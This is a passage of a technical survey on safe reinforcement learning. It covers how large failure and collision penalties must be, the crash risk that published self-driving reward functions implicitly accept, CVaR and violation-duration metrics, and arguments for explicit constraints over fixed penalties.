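| Longest time to failure, H | Most reward before failure | Weight of a charge at step H | Charge per step, C | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
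| 100 steps | 63 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 99 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,120 |

Delay raises the threshold because the agent has longer to collect reward before it fails and because discounting shrinks the penalty. At 500 steps, the agent could already have earned 99 of the 100 points available, while each point of penalty counts for less than a hundredth of a point. Discounting matters more, because its effect grows exponentially with H while the reward levels off at 100.

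The last column applies when the episode ends at failure, as it does in most benchmarks. A single penalty then replaces a penalty of C at every step from then on, so it must be C/(1 − γ), which is 100 times as large as C. Subtracting 0.11 only once, at the end, makes the penalty 100 times too small.

The lemma assumes the worst case, in which the doomed agent earns the highest reward until it fails and the safe agent earns the lowest reward forever. Few tasks favour the doomed agent this much, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

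### Tests on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues based a training algorithm on the lemma and tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. The standard versions of three of these tasks also include a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. The team removed this bonus so that the task reward would not already encode safety.

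The agent learned a model of the robot's motion and practised on predictions up to 10 steps ahead, which let it learn from predicted falls as well as real ones. The discount factor was 0.99, and the algorithm recalculated C from the formula whenever it received a new lowest or highest reward. Over five runs per task, the algorithm earned at least as much reward as four other safe-learning methods, with far fewer failures. The same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as fast but failed more often. When the team set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures and slower learning.

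The robots still failed during training because the lemma describes the best policy for a known system, and these agents were still learning both the policy and the system. To allow for errors in the model, the theory values each action by its worst possible outcome under the model. In practice this made the agents too cautious to explore, so the team used the average outcome instead and gave up the guarantee. The 10-step horizon was also a compromise, because the horizon should be at least as long as the slowest failure takes, but errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead.

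### Why any larger penalty also works

Massiani and colleagues proved a more general result for a single penalty p at the moment of failure. If p is above a finite threshold p*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the kernel. These policies are also optimal for the constrained problem, so no other policy that avoids failure achieves a higher return.

The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. A higher penalty lowers the value of every state outside the kernel, because failure is certain from there. Once the penalty is high enough that leaving the kernel never increases the return, the best policy never incurs the penalty, and raising it further changes neither that policy's actions nor its return. A failure penalty is therefore an exact penalty, like a linear penalty for exceeding a soft limit.

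For the ten-step case in the table, Massiani and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 12.7, compared with 10.6 from the lemma. The difference arises because they also count the step that leads into the irrecoverable state and the reward received in the failure state.

The theorem assumes that the system is deterministic, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that the agent starts inside the kernel. It also assumes a single upper bound on the time to failure from every state outside the kernel. This last assumption can fail in a smooth mathematical model. For example, a pendulum tipped just past the angle its motor can hold falls very slowly at first, and the time it takes grows without limit as its starting position gets closer to that angle. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are inaccurate near the edge, and that real systems do not hover there indefinitely.

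The penalty must also be a fixed amount, applied in full at any failure. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, study a penalty that grows with distance outside the permitted region, so a brief, shallow excursion incurs very little penalty. As the penalty coefficient grows without bound, the optimal value approaches that of the constrained problem, but any finite coefficient still permits excursions.

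### What raises or lowers the threshold

Massiani and colleagues calculate the exact penalty threshold for a robot on a shelf. The robot receives −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the reward is 0. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, so the reward favours driving off. With a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross, a fall that lasts 1 unit, and a discount that shrinks rewards by a factor of e per unit, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4. The threshold rises to 295 if the fall lasts 5 units.

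The designer can avoid most of this increase by penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf instead of when it hits the ground. The same calculation then gives thresholds of 1.6 and 2.0. More generally, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another.

Looking further ahead also lowers the required penalty, up to a point. If the discount shrinks rewards by a factor of e every 0.2 units, the robot with the short fall needs a penalty of 59, because it barely takes the landing into account. If this shrinkage takes 10 units, the threshold is 5.4, slightly above the original 4.4. A far-sighted robot gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the reward lost on the long drive to the end of the shelf.

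The task reward matters as well. In a second example, a simplified satellite has to hold its distance from a planet with a weak thruster, and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues tried three rewards with γ = 0.6:

- A reward of 1 only at the equilibrium point, where the satellite can remain. Any penalty above zero was enough.
- A reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near the right distance, whatever its speed. The penalty had to be 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved still earned reward as it passed through.
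- A penalty for high speed and for using the thruster. The failure penalty had to be 136, because a satellite that could still be saved had to incur these costs to save itself.

The last case affects anyone who combines a failure penalty with the effort penalties of the previous section. Penalising the large actions the agent needs in an emergency makes failure relatively more attractive, so the failure penalty has to be larger.

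### Why an oversized penalty still slows learning

Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, and they advise against choosing an enormous one when the threshold is unknown. Every penalty above the threshold works in their theorem, but the theorem concerns the best policy, and a very large penalty can make that policy harder to find.

Exploration is one reason not to make the penalty too large. Suppose the penalty is 15,120 points, and the random actions an agent tries during training give it a 1% chance of going over the cliff each time it goes near the edge. The agent then loses about 151 points per visit on average, more than the 100 it can earn from the whole task. It learns to avoid the area, even if the best route passes through it and a trained policy could follow that route without risk.

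Large penalties also make it harder for the neural network to estimate how good each state is, because it has to give very different values to two states that look almost alike, one just inside the kernel and one just outside. An error on one side spreads to the other, but the proof treats the two sides as independent. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety with such networks. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for constrained problems, adds that large penalty coefficients make the updates noisier and can leave the agent overly conservative.

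*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) tested penalties of different sizes in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The reward for entering the lava ranged from 0 to −5. Agents with small penalties learned unsafe policies, and agents with large ones took longer to learn.

A later algorithm from the same group sets the penalty automatically. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026), by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the time to failure, but the estimates, and so the penalty, can be far off early in training.

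### Agents that keep some randomness

Some algorithms deliberately keep the policy random. Soft Actor-Critic, for example, rewards the agent for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a coefficient α called the temperature. The best policy then picks each action with probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty is exact for such agents, because this probability is never zero.

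Suppose a state has one safe action and one that leaves the kernel. If the penalty makes the safe action worth 5 more and the temperature α is 1, the agent takes the unsafe action 0.67% of the time. Over 100 steps in such states, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 49%. Raising the difference in value to 10 lowers the rate to about 1 in 22,000, but doubling the temperature brings it back to 0.67%.

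Massiani and von Rohr's team proved that a large enough penalty can push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen positive level. They also proved that above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained problem, and therefore safe. A designer can therefore train with randomness and deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, and in a grid with a cliff, any fixed penalty became too small once the temperature was high enough.

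The randomness has a benefit, because an agent that values having many options avoids states where most actions are unsafe. The team trained a pendulum with a penalty of 90 for tipping beyond 90°, and rewarded it for leaning towards an angle that its motor was too weak to hold. They then tested each policy by having it take its most likely action at every step, while adding random disturbances of up to half the maximum torque. Policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, and those trained at 0.5 did so in nearly all. The more robust policies stayed closer to upright, so they earned less reward. In the same experiment with a hopping robot, high temperatures led some agents to stand still.

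### A penalty as a number of detour steps

In a task where every step has a cost, a penalty can also be understood more intuitively, as the length of a detour. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) defines the penalty for entering an unwanted region as a multiple of the cost of a step, and describes that multiple as the number of steps the agent may detour to avoid the region.

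Suppose the penalty for each step is 0.1 and the multiple is 20, so the penalty for a step into an unwanted region is 2. A direct route of 10 steps, one of them through the region, has a total penalty of 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. A detour of 25 steps has a total penalty of 2.5, so the agent takes it. If the only detour is 40 steps long, its total penalty is 4, and the agent cuts through the region. To rule this out, the multiple has to be at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour the agent could need.

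Leahy and colleagues use the same multiple to rank several kinds of bad behaviour. With a multiple of 20, the penalty is 0.1 for a step, 2 for passing through an unwanted region, 40 for passing through a forbidden one, and 800 for ending the task in entirely the wrong place. If no route needs more than 20 steps, even a route wholly in unwanted regions has a total penalty no larger than that for a single step into a forbidden one. The agent therefore commits a worse violation only when it has no other way to reach the goal.

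These penalties grow quickly. With a multiple of 100, the penalty for the worst outcome is a million times the penalty for a step. Leahy and colleagues found that their penalties made it harder for training to converge, partly because an untrained agent receives very negative rewards. They let the agents learn to reach their goals before adding the penalties. They also note that a smaller multiple than the theory requires is often enough in practice.

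### When chance alone can cause failure

The threshold results require a policy that never fails. If a gust of wind can blow the cart off the track whatever the agent does, the kernel is empty. Massiani and colleagues expected their 2021 theorem to extend to random disturbances as long as some policy can withstand all of them. If none can, they suggested limiting the risk of failure directly. They expected a failure penalty to produce a worse policy than the best one within that limit.

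Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their lemma to stochastic systems. An action is acceptable if, after taking it, the agent can keep its probability of failure below p. They assume that any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their condition on C requires qγ^H to be greater than p, but they note that q is at most p, so no penalty can meet the condition as stated. The difficulty arises because an acceptable action can itself carry a risk of failure of almost p, so a higher penalty lowers its value too.

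Other definitions of safety allow for some risk. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a state as viable if some policy can avoid failure with a stated high probability over a limited number of steps. In *ROSARL*, a safe policy is one that makes the probability of failure as low as possible, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a penalty that is large enough to produce it:

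(r_max − r_min) × D/K.

D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish the task. K, called controllability, is roughly the smallest difference in the probability of failure that a change of policy can make. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and D is 10, the penalty is 10 when the agent fully controls whether it fails (K = 1). The penalty rises to 100 when changing the policy shifts the probability of failure by only 0.1 (K = 0.1), because it must be ten times as large to have the same average effect when the shift is a tenth as big.

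They tested this in the lava grid by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. As the share of random actions rose from 0 to 50%, the algorithm learned larger penalties and the agent took longer, safer routes. The agent still fell in more often, because it started next to the lava.

Suppose that in gusty weather a fast route earns the cart 50 points with a 2% chance of going over the cliff, and a slow route earns 40 with a 1% chance. The slow route is better once the penalty exceeds 1,000, since it gives up 10 points to avoid one percentage point of risk. The penalty sets how many points a reduction in risk is worth. If every other route is more dangerous than the slow one, even a penalty of a million leaves the cart with a 1% chance of going over.

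## How much risk does a given penalty accept?

A penalty for risk implies a level of risk above which the agent would get more reward by not acting. A designer can calculate that level from the reward function before training. Knox and colleagues did so for published self-driving reward functions and found that none of those they could test required safer driving than a drunk teenager's.

### Solving for the indifference point

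The calculation needs three outcomes: a safe default that the agent can always achieve, usually by doing nothing, and the success and the failure that a risky course can lead to. If G is the return, the indifference point is the probability of success p that solves

G(default) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(failure).

Taking the risk has a higher expected return than the default if the true chance of success is above p, and a lower one if it is below p. Such a p exists whenever the default's return lies between the returns of success and failure.

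Suppose a car earns 1 point for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −λ for a crash, and that crashes happen halfway on average. Then 0 = p − (1 − p)λ, which gives

p/(1 − p) = λ.

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. With λ = 100, the car breaks even at 100 successful trips per crash. Those trips cover 1,000 km and the failed one adds 5 km, so the break-even rate is one crash per 1,005 km.

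The same equation gives the penalty needed to require a human standard of driving. *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2017) reports police-reported crashes in the United States in 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 112,000 km, and drivers in their fifties had 315, or one per 511,000 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 3,000 km, by multiplying the crash risk for that age group by 37.

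| Driver | Kilometres per crash | λ needed for a 10 km trip |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–17, drunk | 3,000 | 300 |
| Aged 16–17 | 112,000 | 11,200 |
| Aged 50–59 | 511,000 | 51,100 |

These rates show how safely people drive, but people may drive much more safely than they need to for a trip to be worth making. Knox and colleagues use the rates only as very rough bounds. American law lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, so the limit society accepts presumably lies between 3,000 and 112,000 km per crash.

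They also suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, which gives another way to choose λ. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Among drivers in their fifties, about one reported crash in 252 is fatal. Assuming one death per fatal crash, deaths alone cost an average of about $46,000 per reported crash. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 to the passenger, λ is 4,600 and the reward accepts one crash per 46,000 km. Including injuries and repairs would raise λ and lower the accepted crash rate.

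### What nine published rewards accept

Most driving rewards accumulate along the way, per metre or per second, which makes the penalty needed much larger. If a full trip earns R points and the car crashes halfway, its return is R/2 − λ. Staying parked, at 0 points, beats certain failure only if λ is more than R/2. Above that, the indifference equation simplifies to

kilometres per crash = λ / (reward per kilometre).

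At 1 point per metre, demanding the sober teenager's crash rate takes a penalty of 112 million points.

Knox and colleagues studied ten publications, often writing to the researchers for missing details, and could do the calculation for nine. In seven of the nine, a drive that ended in a crash halfway had a higher return than staying parked. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane. A drive that ends in a crash after 500 metres therefore has a return of 501 points, including a small bonus for speed. In another of the seven, a car at 60 km/h gains 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so under two tenths of a second of driving offsets the penalty.

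One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game and had no collision penalty. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the game. Without that reward, the count is six out of eight.

The strictest of the nine reward functions was for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds on routes of about 40 metres. The function subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for each acceleration, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash at v metres per second. A successful drive returns about −31. Standing still until the two-minute limit returns −120, and a crash at the average speed of 1.35 metres per second returns about −2,340. The indifference point is therefore p = 0.962, or one crash per 1.02 km. On the figures above, the drunk teenager drives about 3,000 times as far between crashes, though Knox and colleagues put the ratio at 2,000.

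The remaining reward, for crossing intersections, gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. With a time limit of 20 seconds, a car that waits the whole time loses 1 point, and the reward accepts one crash per 110 metres. When something blocked the car's view, the limit was 60 seconds, so a waiting car lost 3 points. If a successful crossing takes as long as before, the reward then accepts one crash per 47 metres, which is more than double the crash rate accepted with the shorter limit.

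Knox and colleagues left discounting out of these calculations, although nearly all the publications used it in training. Discounting moves the indifference point. In the 10 km example, suppose the trip takes 200 decisions and γ is 0.99. A crash halfway counts for 37% of its penalty and arrival for only 13% of its reward, so λ = 100 has the same effect as λ = 273 without discounting. If the reward accumulates along the way instead, discounting tends to make the agent more tolerant of crashes, because the reward for the next few metres counts almost in full and a distant crash hardly counts.

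### Agents that drive more safely than their reward requires

A trained agent may take much less risk than its reward's indifference point allows. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated cars earn 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. If a collision ended the trip, driving would break even with staying put when 57% of trips ended in one. The cars actually carry on after a collision, so one that hits another car and still reaches its goal ends with 0.25, more than it would get for staying put. Yet the trained cars reached their goals in 99.8% of unseen test scenes, and collisions and departures together stayed below 0.8%. Presumably most scenes offered a safe route that was nearly as quick as a dangerous one, so even a small penalty was enough to make the safe route the better choice.

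The size of the penalty matters when safety requires giving something up, such as time spent waiting for a gap in heavy traffic. A low crash rate in training is also weak evidence of safety in other conditions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested cars trained with a simple reward for reaching a goal without colliding or leaving the road. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal. In 1,000 scenes chosen for difficult interactions, the average score was 59 out of 100 when the other cars were similarly trained, and 37 when they replayed recorded human drives. Replayed cars cannot react, which makes that test harder, but scores also fell against most other kinds of traffic, including a standard rule-based model (45).

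### The case for a low penalty

A realistic penalty could stop an untrained car from learning to drive, just as an oversized one makes the cart avoid the cliff edge altogether. With λ = 11,200, a car that crashes on one trip in 100 loses an average of about 111 points per trip. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an extreme case in which agents that received −1 for a collision and nothing for progress settled at speeds close to zero.

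Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. A designer can start from a policy that already drives well, or start with a low weight on collisions and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The low weight is only a temporary aid, and the final reward still defines the best policy. In the 10 km example, driving is worthwhile only if λ is below the number of successful trips per crash, which is 9 when one trip in ten ends in a crash and 99 when one in a hundred does. The reply is plausible, but they did not test it and list such a demonstration as future work.

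Rare crashes also make it hard to measure whether a policy is good enough. Suppose a car crashes once in 11,200 trips and λ is 11,200. The average return is close to zero, but the return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 106 points, because almost every trip earns 1 and very few lose 11,200. Estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.1 takes more than a million trips, or about 11 million km. Simulators can now supply that much driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, and the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

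### Rewards since 2024

Reviews of the field give little sign that designers have started to check how much risk their rewards accept. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many papers use a fixed collision penalty chosen by hand. They note that such a penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. Most of the papers simply add the reward terms together. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, and they consider at least some of those checks impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving.

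*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. Collision penalties were among the most common reward terms in these papers. The review classifies reward terms by purpose and by how often the agent receives them, but does not compare the sizes of the penalties or the risks they imply.

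In recent reward functions, penalties are still about the same size as the reward for arriving. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arrival and −50 for a collision. If only those two terms count and staying parked earns 0, driving is worthwhile until two trips in three end in a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On the same basis, driving is worthwhile even if the car hits a pedestrian on 62% of trips. Both rewards also have per-step terms, which would shift these figures.

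A designer who sets a lenient reward does not necessarily accept the risk. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) assigns a return of −5 to any 3.2-second stretch that includes a collision or a clear departure from the road, but its training method adds further penalties outside the reward. Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, gives each simulated car a random collision coefficient between 0 and 1, compared with a reward of 0.25 per waypoint, to fill the roads with a variety of drivers, including careless ones.

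Ending the episode at a crash also acts as a penalty, because the car loses the reward it would have earned later. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports safe policies with no collision penalty at all when a crash ends all further reward, and attributes this to a shaping reward that helps the agent anticipate danger. But losing later reward does not make crashing worse than staying parked, since a parked car earns nothing either. The loss is also small. If reward accumulates evenly and crashes happen halfway through a trip, a 1% chance of crashing lowers the expected return by 0.5%, so a riskier driving style that earns 1% more per completed trip would still have a higher expected return.

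### Weighting a crash by its severity

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a fixed crash penalty is the same for a minor bump at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. It also provides no incentive to brake once a crash has become unavoidable.

Some designers make the penalty grow with the car's speed v at impact. LeTS-Drive uses v² + 0.5, which grows roughly in proportion to the energy of the impact, and Sisask uses 1 + 0.1v. The table compares the two penalties, each scaled to equal 1 at 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

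| Penalty | 2 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 0.1v | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| v² + 0.5 | 0.045 | 1 | 4.0 |

With the squared version, about 22 crashes at 2 metres per second add up to the same penalty as one at 10. With the linear version, two of the slow crashes carry a larger penalty than the fast one. The accepted crash rate also depends on speed. If the LeTS-Drive car crashed at 5 metres per second instead of 1.35, with everything else unchanged, its reward would accept one crash per 11 km instead of one per kilometre.

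The car's speed is an imperfect measure of harm, since a stationary car can be hit by a fast one. Other designers set the penalty by what the car hits or by the damage done. Abouelazm and colleagues note that damage is extremely difficult to calculate outside a simulator. Penalties that depend on what the car hits contain a judgement about how bad each kind of crash is. If the penalty is −15 for hitting a pedestrian and −10 for hitting a vehicle, hitting two pedestrians counts as being as bad as hitting three vehicles.

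Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a severity-weighted collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as being a second or two from a collision. A collision penalty alone cannot distinguish a near miss from careful driving, but the continuous penalty can. With the continuous penalty, enough near misses can also add up to the same penalty as a crash. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* includes such a penalty in a version of its reward used for comparison. At a distance of 0.1 from another vehicle, in the units of that reward, a car loses 2.7 points per step. After 19 steps it has lost 51 points, more than the 50 it would lose by colliding.

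### What an average cost hides

A cost budget that limits only the average has a similar problem. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the average treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Suppose one car scrapes the kerb on every trip, at a cost of 1, and another hits a vehicle on 1% of trips, at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 1 per trip, so any such budget permits both or neither. If a collision cost 1,000 instead, a budget of 1 would rule out the second car but still permit one that collides on 0.1% of trips.

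A designer who wants to tell the two cars apart can limit the average cost over the worst fraction α of trips, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the car that scrapes the kerb, this average is 1 whatever α is. For the car that collides, it is 2 over the worst half of trips, 20 over the worst 5% and 100 over the worst 1%. With a cap of 5, the colliding car would pass at α = 50% and fail at α = 5%. A smaller α is more sensitive to rare failures but needs more data, because at 1% only one trip in a hundred contributes to the estimate.

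Eckel and colleagues measured the average cost per episode for five training algorithms, both over all episodes and over the worst half. In Circle2D, their own test task, an agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a circle, and each step inside the forbidden part adds 1 to the cost. The limit was an average cost of 5 per episode. On one version of the task, policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had an average cost of 4.94, just within the limit, but 6.35 over the worst half. In a separate navigation task, CPO's average was 42.6 and its worst-half average was exactly twice that, 85.2, so the better half of its episodes had no cost.

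One of the five algorithms, WCSAC, puts its limit directly on the worst-half average. It kept that average below 5 on all four versions of Circle2D, though Eckel and colleagues describe its policies as very conservative and poor at exploring. On three standard robot tasks with a limit of 25, even its overall average cost was between 42 and 93, so limiting the worst outcomes did not ensure that the agent learned to meet the limit. These results come from only three training runs per task.

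### The longest run of violations

Two episodes with the same total cost can also differ in how the cost is spread over time. Eckel and colleagues compare two Circle2D paths with similar total costs, one of which spends up to 8 consecutive steps in the forbidden area and the other at most 3. They argue that a long violation is more harmful than a few brief ones. It also teaches the agent less, because brief crossings show where the boundary is.

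To calculate their metric, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), Eckel and colleagues divide the longest run of costly steps in each episode by the episode's length. A run of 8 in a 50-step episode gives 0.16, and a run of 3 gives 0.06. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these over the batches. They calculate the EMCC separately for each third of training, and can restrict it to the worst batches, as CVaR does for costs.

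On the hardest version of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per step over the whole of training, 0.11. But in the final third, the EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer. Dividing by episode length also corrects for episodes that end early. In a task with a hopping robot, one algorithm appeared safer than another early in training because its total costs were lower, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

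A low EMCC does not show that a policy is safe. On three versions of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag learned to drive through the forbidden area by the shortest route. Late in training, it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms, about 0.2, but its average cost was at least 9 against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore read EMCC together with the total cost. EMCC also measures only how long a violation lasts, so a fatal one-step collision counts as a run of one. This makes it better suited to harm that builds up, such as a motor overheating, than to crashes.

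## Can a fixed penalty replace a stated limit?

Most of the driving rewards in the previous section accept far more crashes than their designers would presumably have agreed to in writing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that designers should write such limits down and train towards them. They consider a fixed penalty the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement, for three reasons. Sometimes no coefficient produces the wanted result. When one does, finding it can take many training runs. And anyone can relax the requirement by lowering the coefficient, without saying so. Their criticism applies to penalties that multiply the whole cost by a constant, not to penalties on only the part of a cost that exceeds a stated limit.

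### When no coefficient gives the wanted result

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the first reason with a problem that can be solved by hand. The goal is to find the angle x between 0° and 90° that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. Here cos x stands for poor task performance and sin x for a cost. As x increases, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the best choice is the largest angle the limit allows. For ε = 0.5, this is 30°, where cos x is about 0.87.

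With a fixed penalty, the problem is to minimise cos x + c sin x for some coefficient c. The graph of this sum is concave for every c, so its lowest point is always at one end.

| Angle | cos x | sin x | Total, c = 0.58 | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 2 |

Any c below 1 gives 90°, at twice the permitted cost. Any c above 1 gives 0°, which uses none of the allowance and gives the worst possible performance. At c = 1, the two angles score equally. The 0.58 in the table is the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, the rate at which performance would improve if the designer loosened the limit slightly. It would be the right coefficient in a better-behaved problem, but here it makes 30° the worst of all the angles.

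The cause is the shape of the trade-off. On a graph of performance against cost, the available choices form a quarter circle that bulges away from the ideal corner, where both are zero. A fixed penalty can reach only the points that a straight line touches first as it moves out from that corner, and on this curve those are the two ends. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't easily check for a bulge in advance, because that requires knowing the trade-off around the limit, which is what solving the constrained problem would reveal.

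The same problem can arise with the cart. Its full-throttle policy takes 100 steps and 100 units of fuel, and its half-throttle policy takes 200 steps and 50 units. Suppose the only other policy takes 170 steps and 80 units. With a cap of 80 units per trip, the third policy is the fastest permitted. Under a fuel penalty, it beats full throttle only if λ is above 3.5 and half throttle only if λ is below 1, so no value of λ makes it the best policy.

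If the cap applies to the average over many trips, the designer can do better by using full throttle on 60% of trips and half throttle on the rest. This also averages 80 units, but takes only 140 steps. Choosing between two policies at random makes every point on the straight line between them available, which fills in the bulge.

### When the best permitted policy is random

A fixed penalty still cannot pick out the right mixture. Csaba Szepesvári shows this in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), using a problem with two states, left and right. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. There it can stay and earn 0, or move right and earn 1. On the right it can only stay and earn 1. A second reward differs only in that moving right earns −1, and the designer requires its average to be at least zero. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step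 counts.

If the agent stays on the left with probability p, its average second reward is

0.25 − 0.75(1 − p),

which reaches zero at p = 2/3. The main reward averages 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p), so it falls as p rises, and the best permitted policy has the smallest permitted p. That policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. Always staying earns half as much, and always moving earns 1 but breaks the limit.

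Adding λ times the second reward to the first makes moving right worth 1 − λ and staying worth 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every value of p gives the same total, so the wanted policy ties for best with the policy that always moves. Szepesvári calls it a "scalarization fallacy" to think that the correct multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. Every ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that involves no randomness, so no reward can make a random policy the only best one.

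The right probability also depends on how often the agent starts on the left, which the combined reward leaves out. If it starts there 90% of the time, the best permitted policy stays with probability 0.89. If it starts there half the time or less, the agent can always move. The switch stays at λ = 1 in all these cases.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to a real task. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either area, and from an area it can stay or return. If it chooses evenly at random at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the most time at the base that the requirements allow. A designer could instead give 1 point per step at the base and a fixed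 bonus per step in each area. If either bonus is above 1, the robot scores highest by staying in the area with the larger bonus. If both are below 1, it scores highest by returning to the base immediately after every visit, so it spends half its time there and too little in at least one area. The wanted policy scores highest only when both bonuses are exactly 1, and then every other policy scores the same.

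This failure may be small in a large task. Szepesvári notes that with n constraints, some best policy randomises in at most n states. With a single budget and thousands of states, a policy without randomness may therefore perform almost as well. The difference is large when the one random choice is between two very different routes, as it is for the cart.

Designers may also have reasons to avoid random policies. Szepesvári mentions accountability and the difficulty of explaining decisions, for example in autonomous driving. But ruling out randomness makes the constrained problem much harder. Even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

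### Acceptable sets that no reward can mark out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a better-designed reward could succeed where a weighted penalty fails. In their setup, a designer lists the acceptable policies, all of them deterministic. A reward expresses the list if every policy on it has the highest possible return and every other policy has a lower one. They proved that some lists cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

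One of their examples has two states and two actions, and it applies to a motor that can withstand only one burst of full power. Suppose a robot crosses two rooms, using either low or full power in each. Three of its four policies are acceptable, but using full power in both rooms is not. If a reward makes both "full, then low" and "low, then full" optimal, then full power is an optimal action in each room. A policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so using full power in both rooms is optimal too.

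Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies only have to score higher than unacceptable ones. A reward of one point for each room crossed at low power meets this standard, since the acceptable policies score 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one scores 0. However, an agent trained on this reward learns to use low power throughout, so the reward discourages the one burst the designer was willing to allow.

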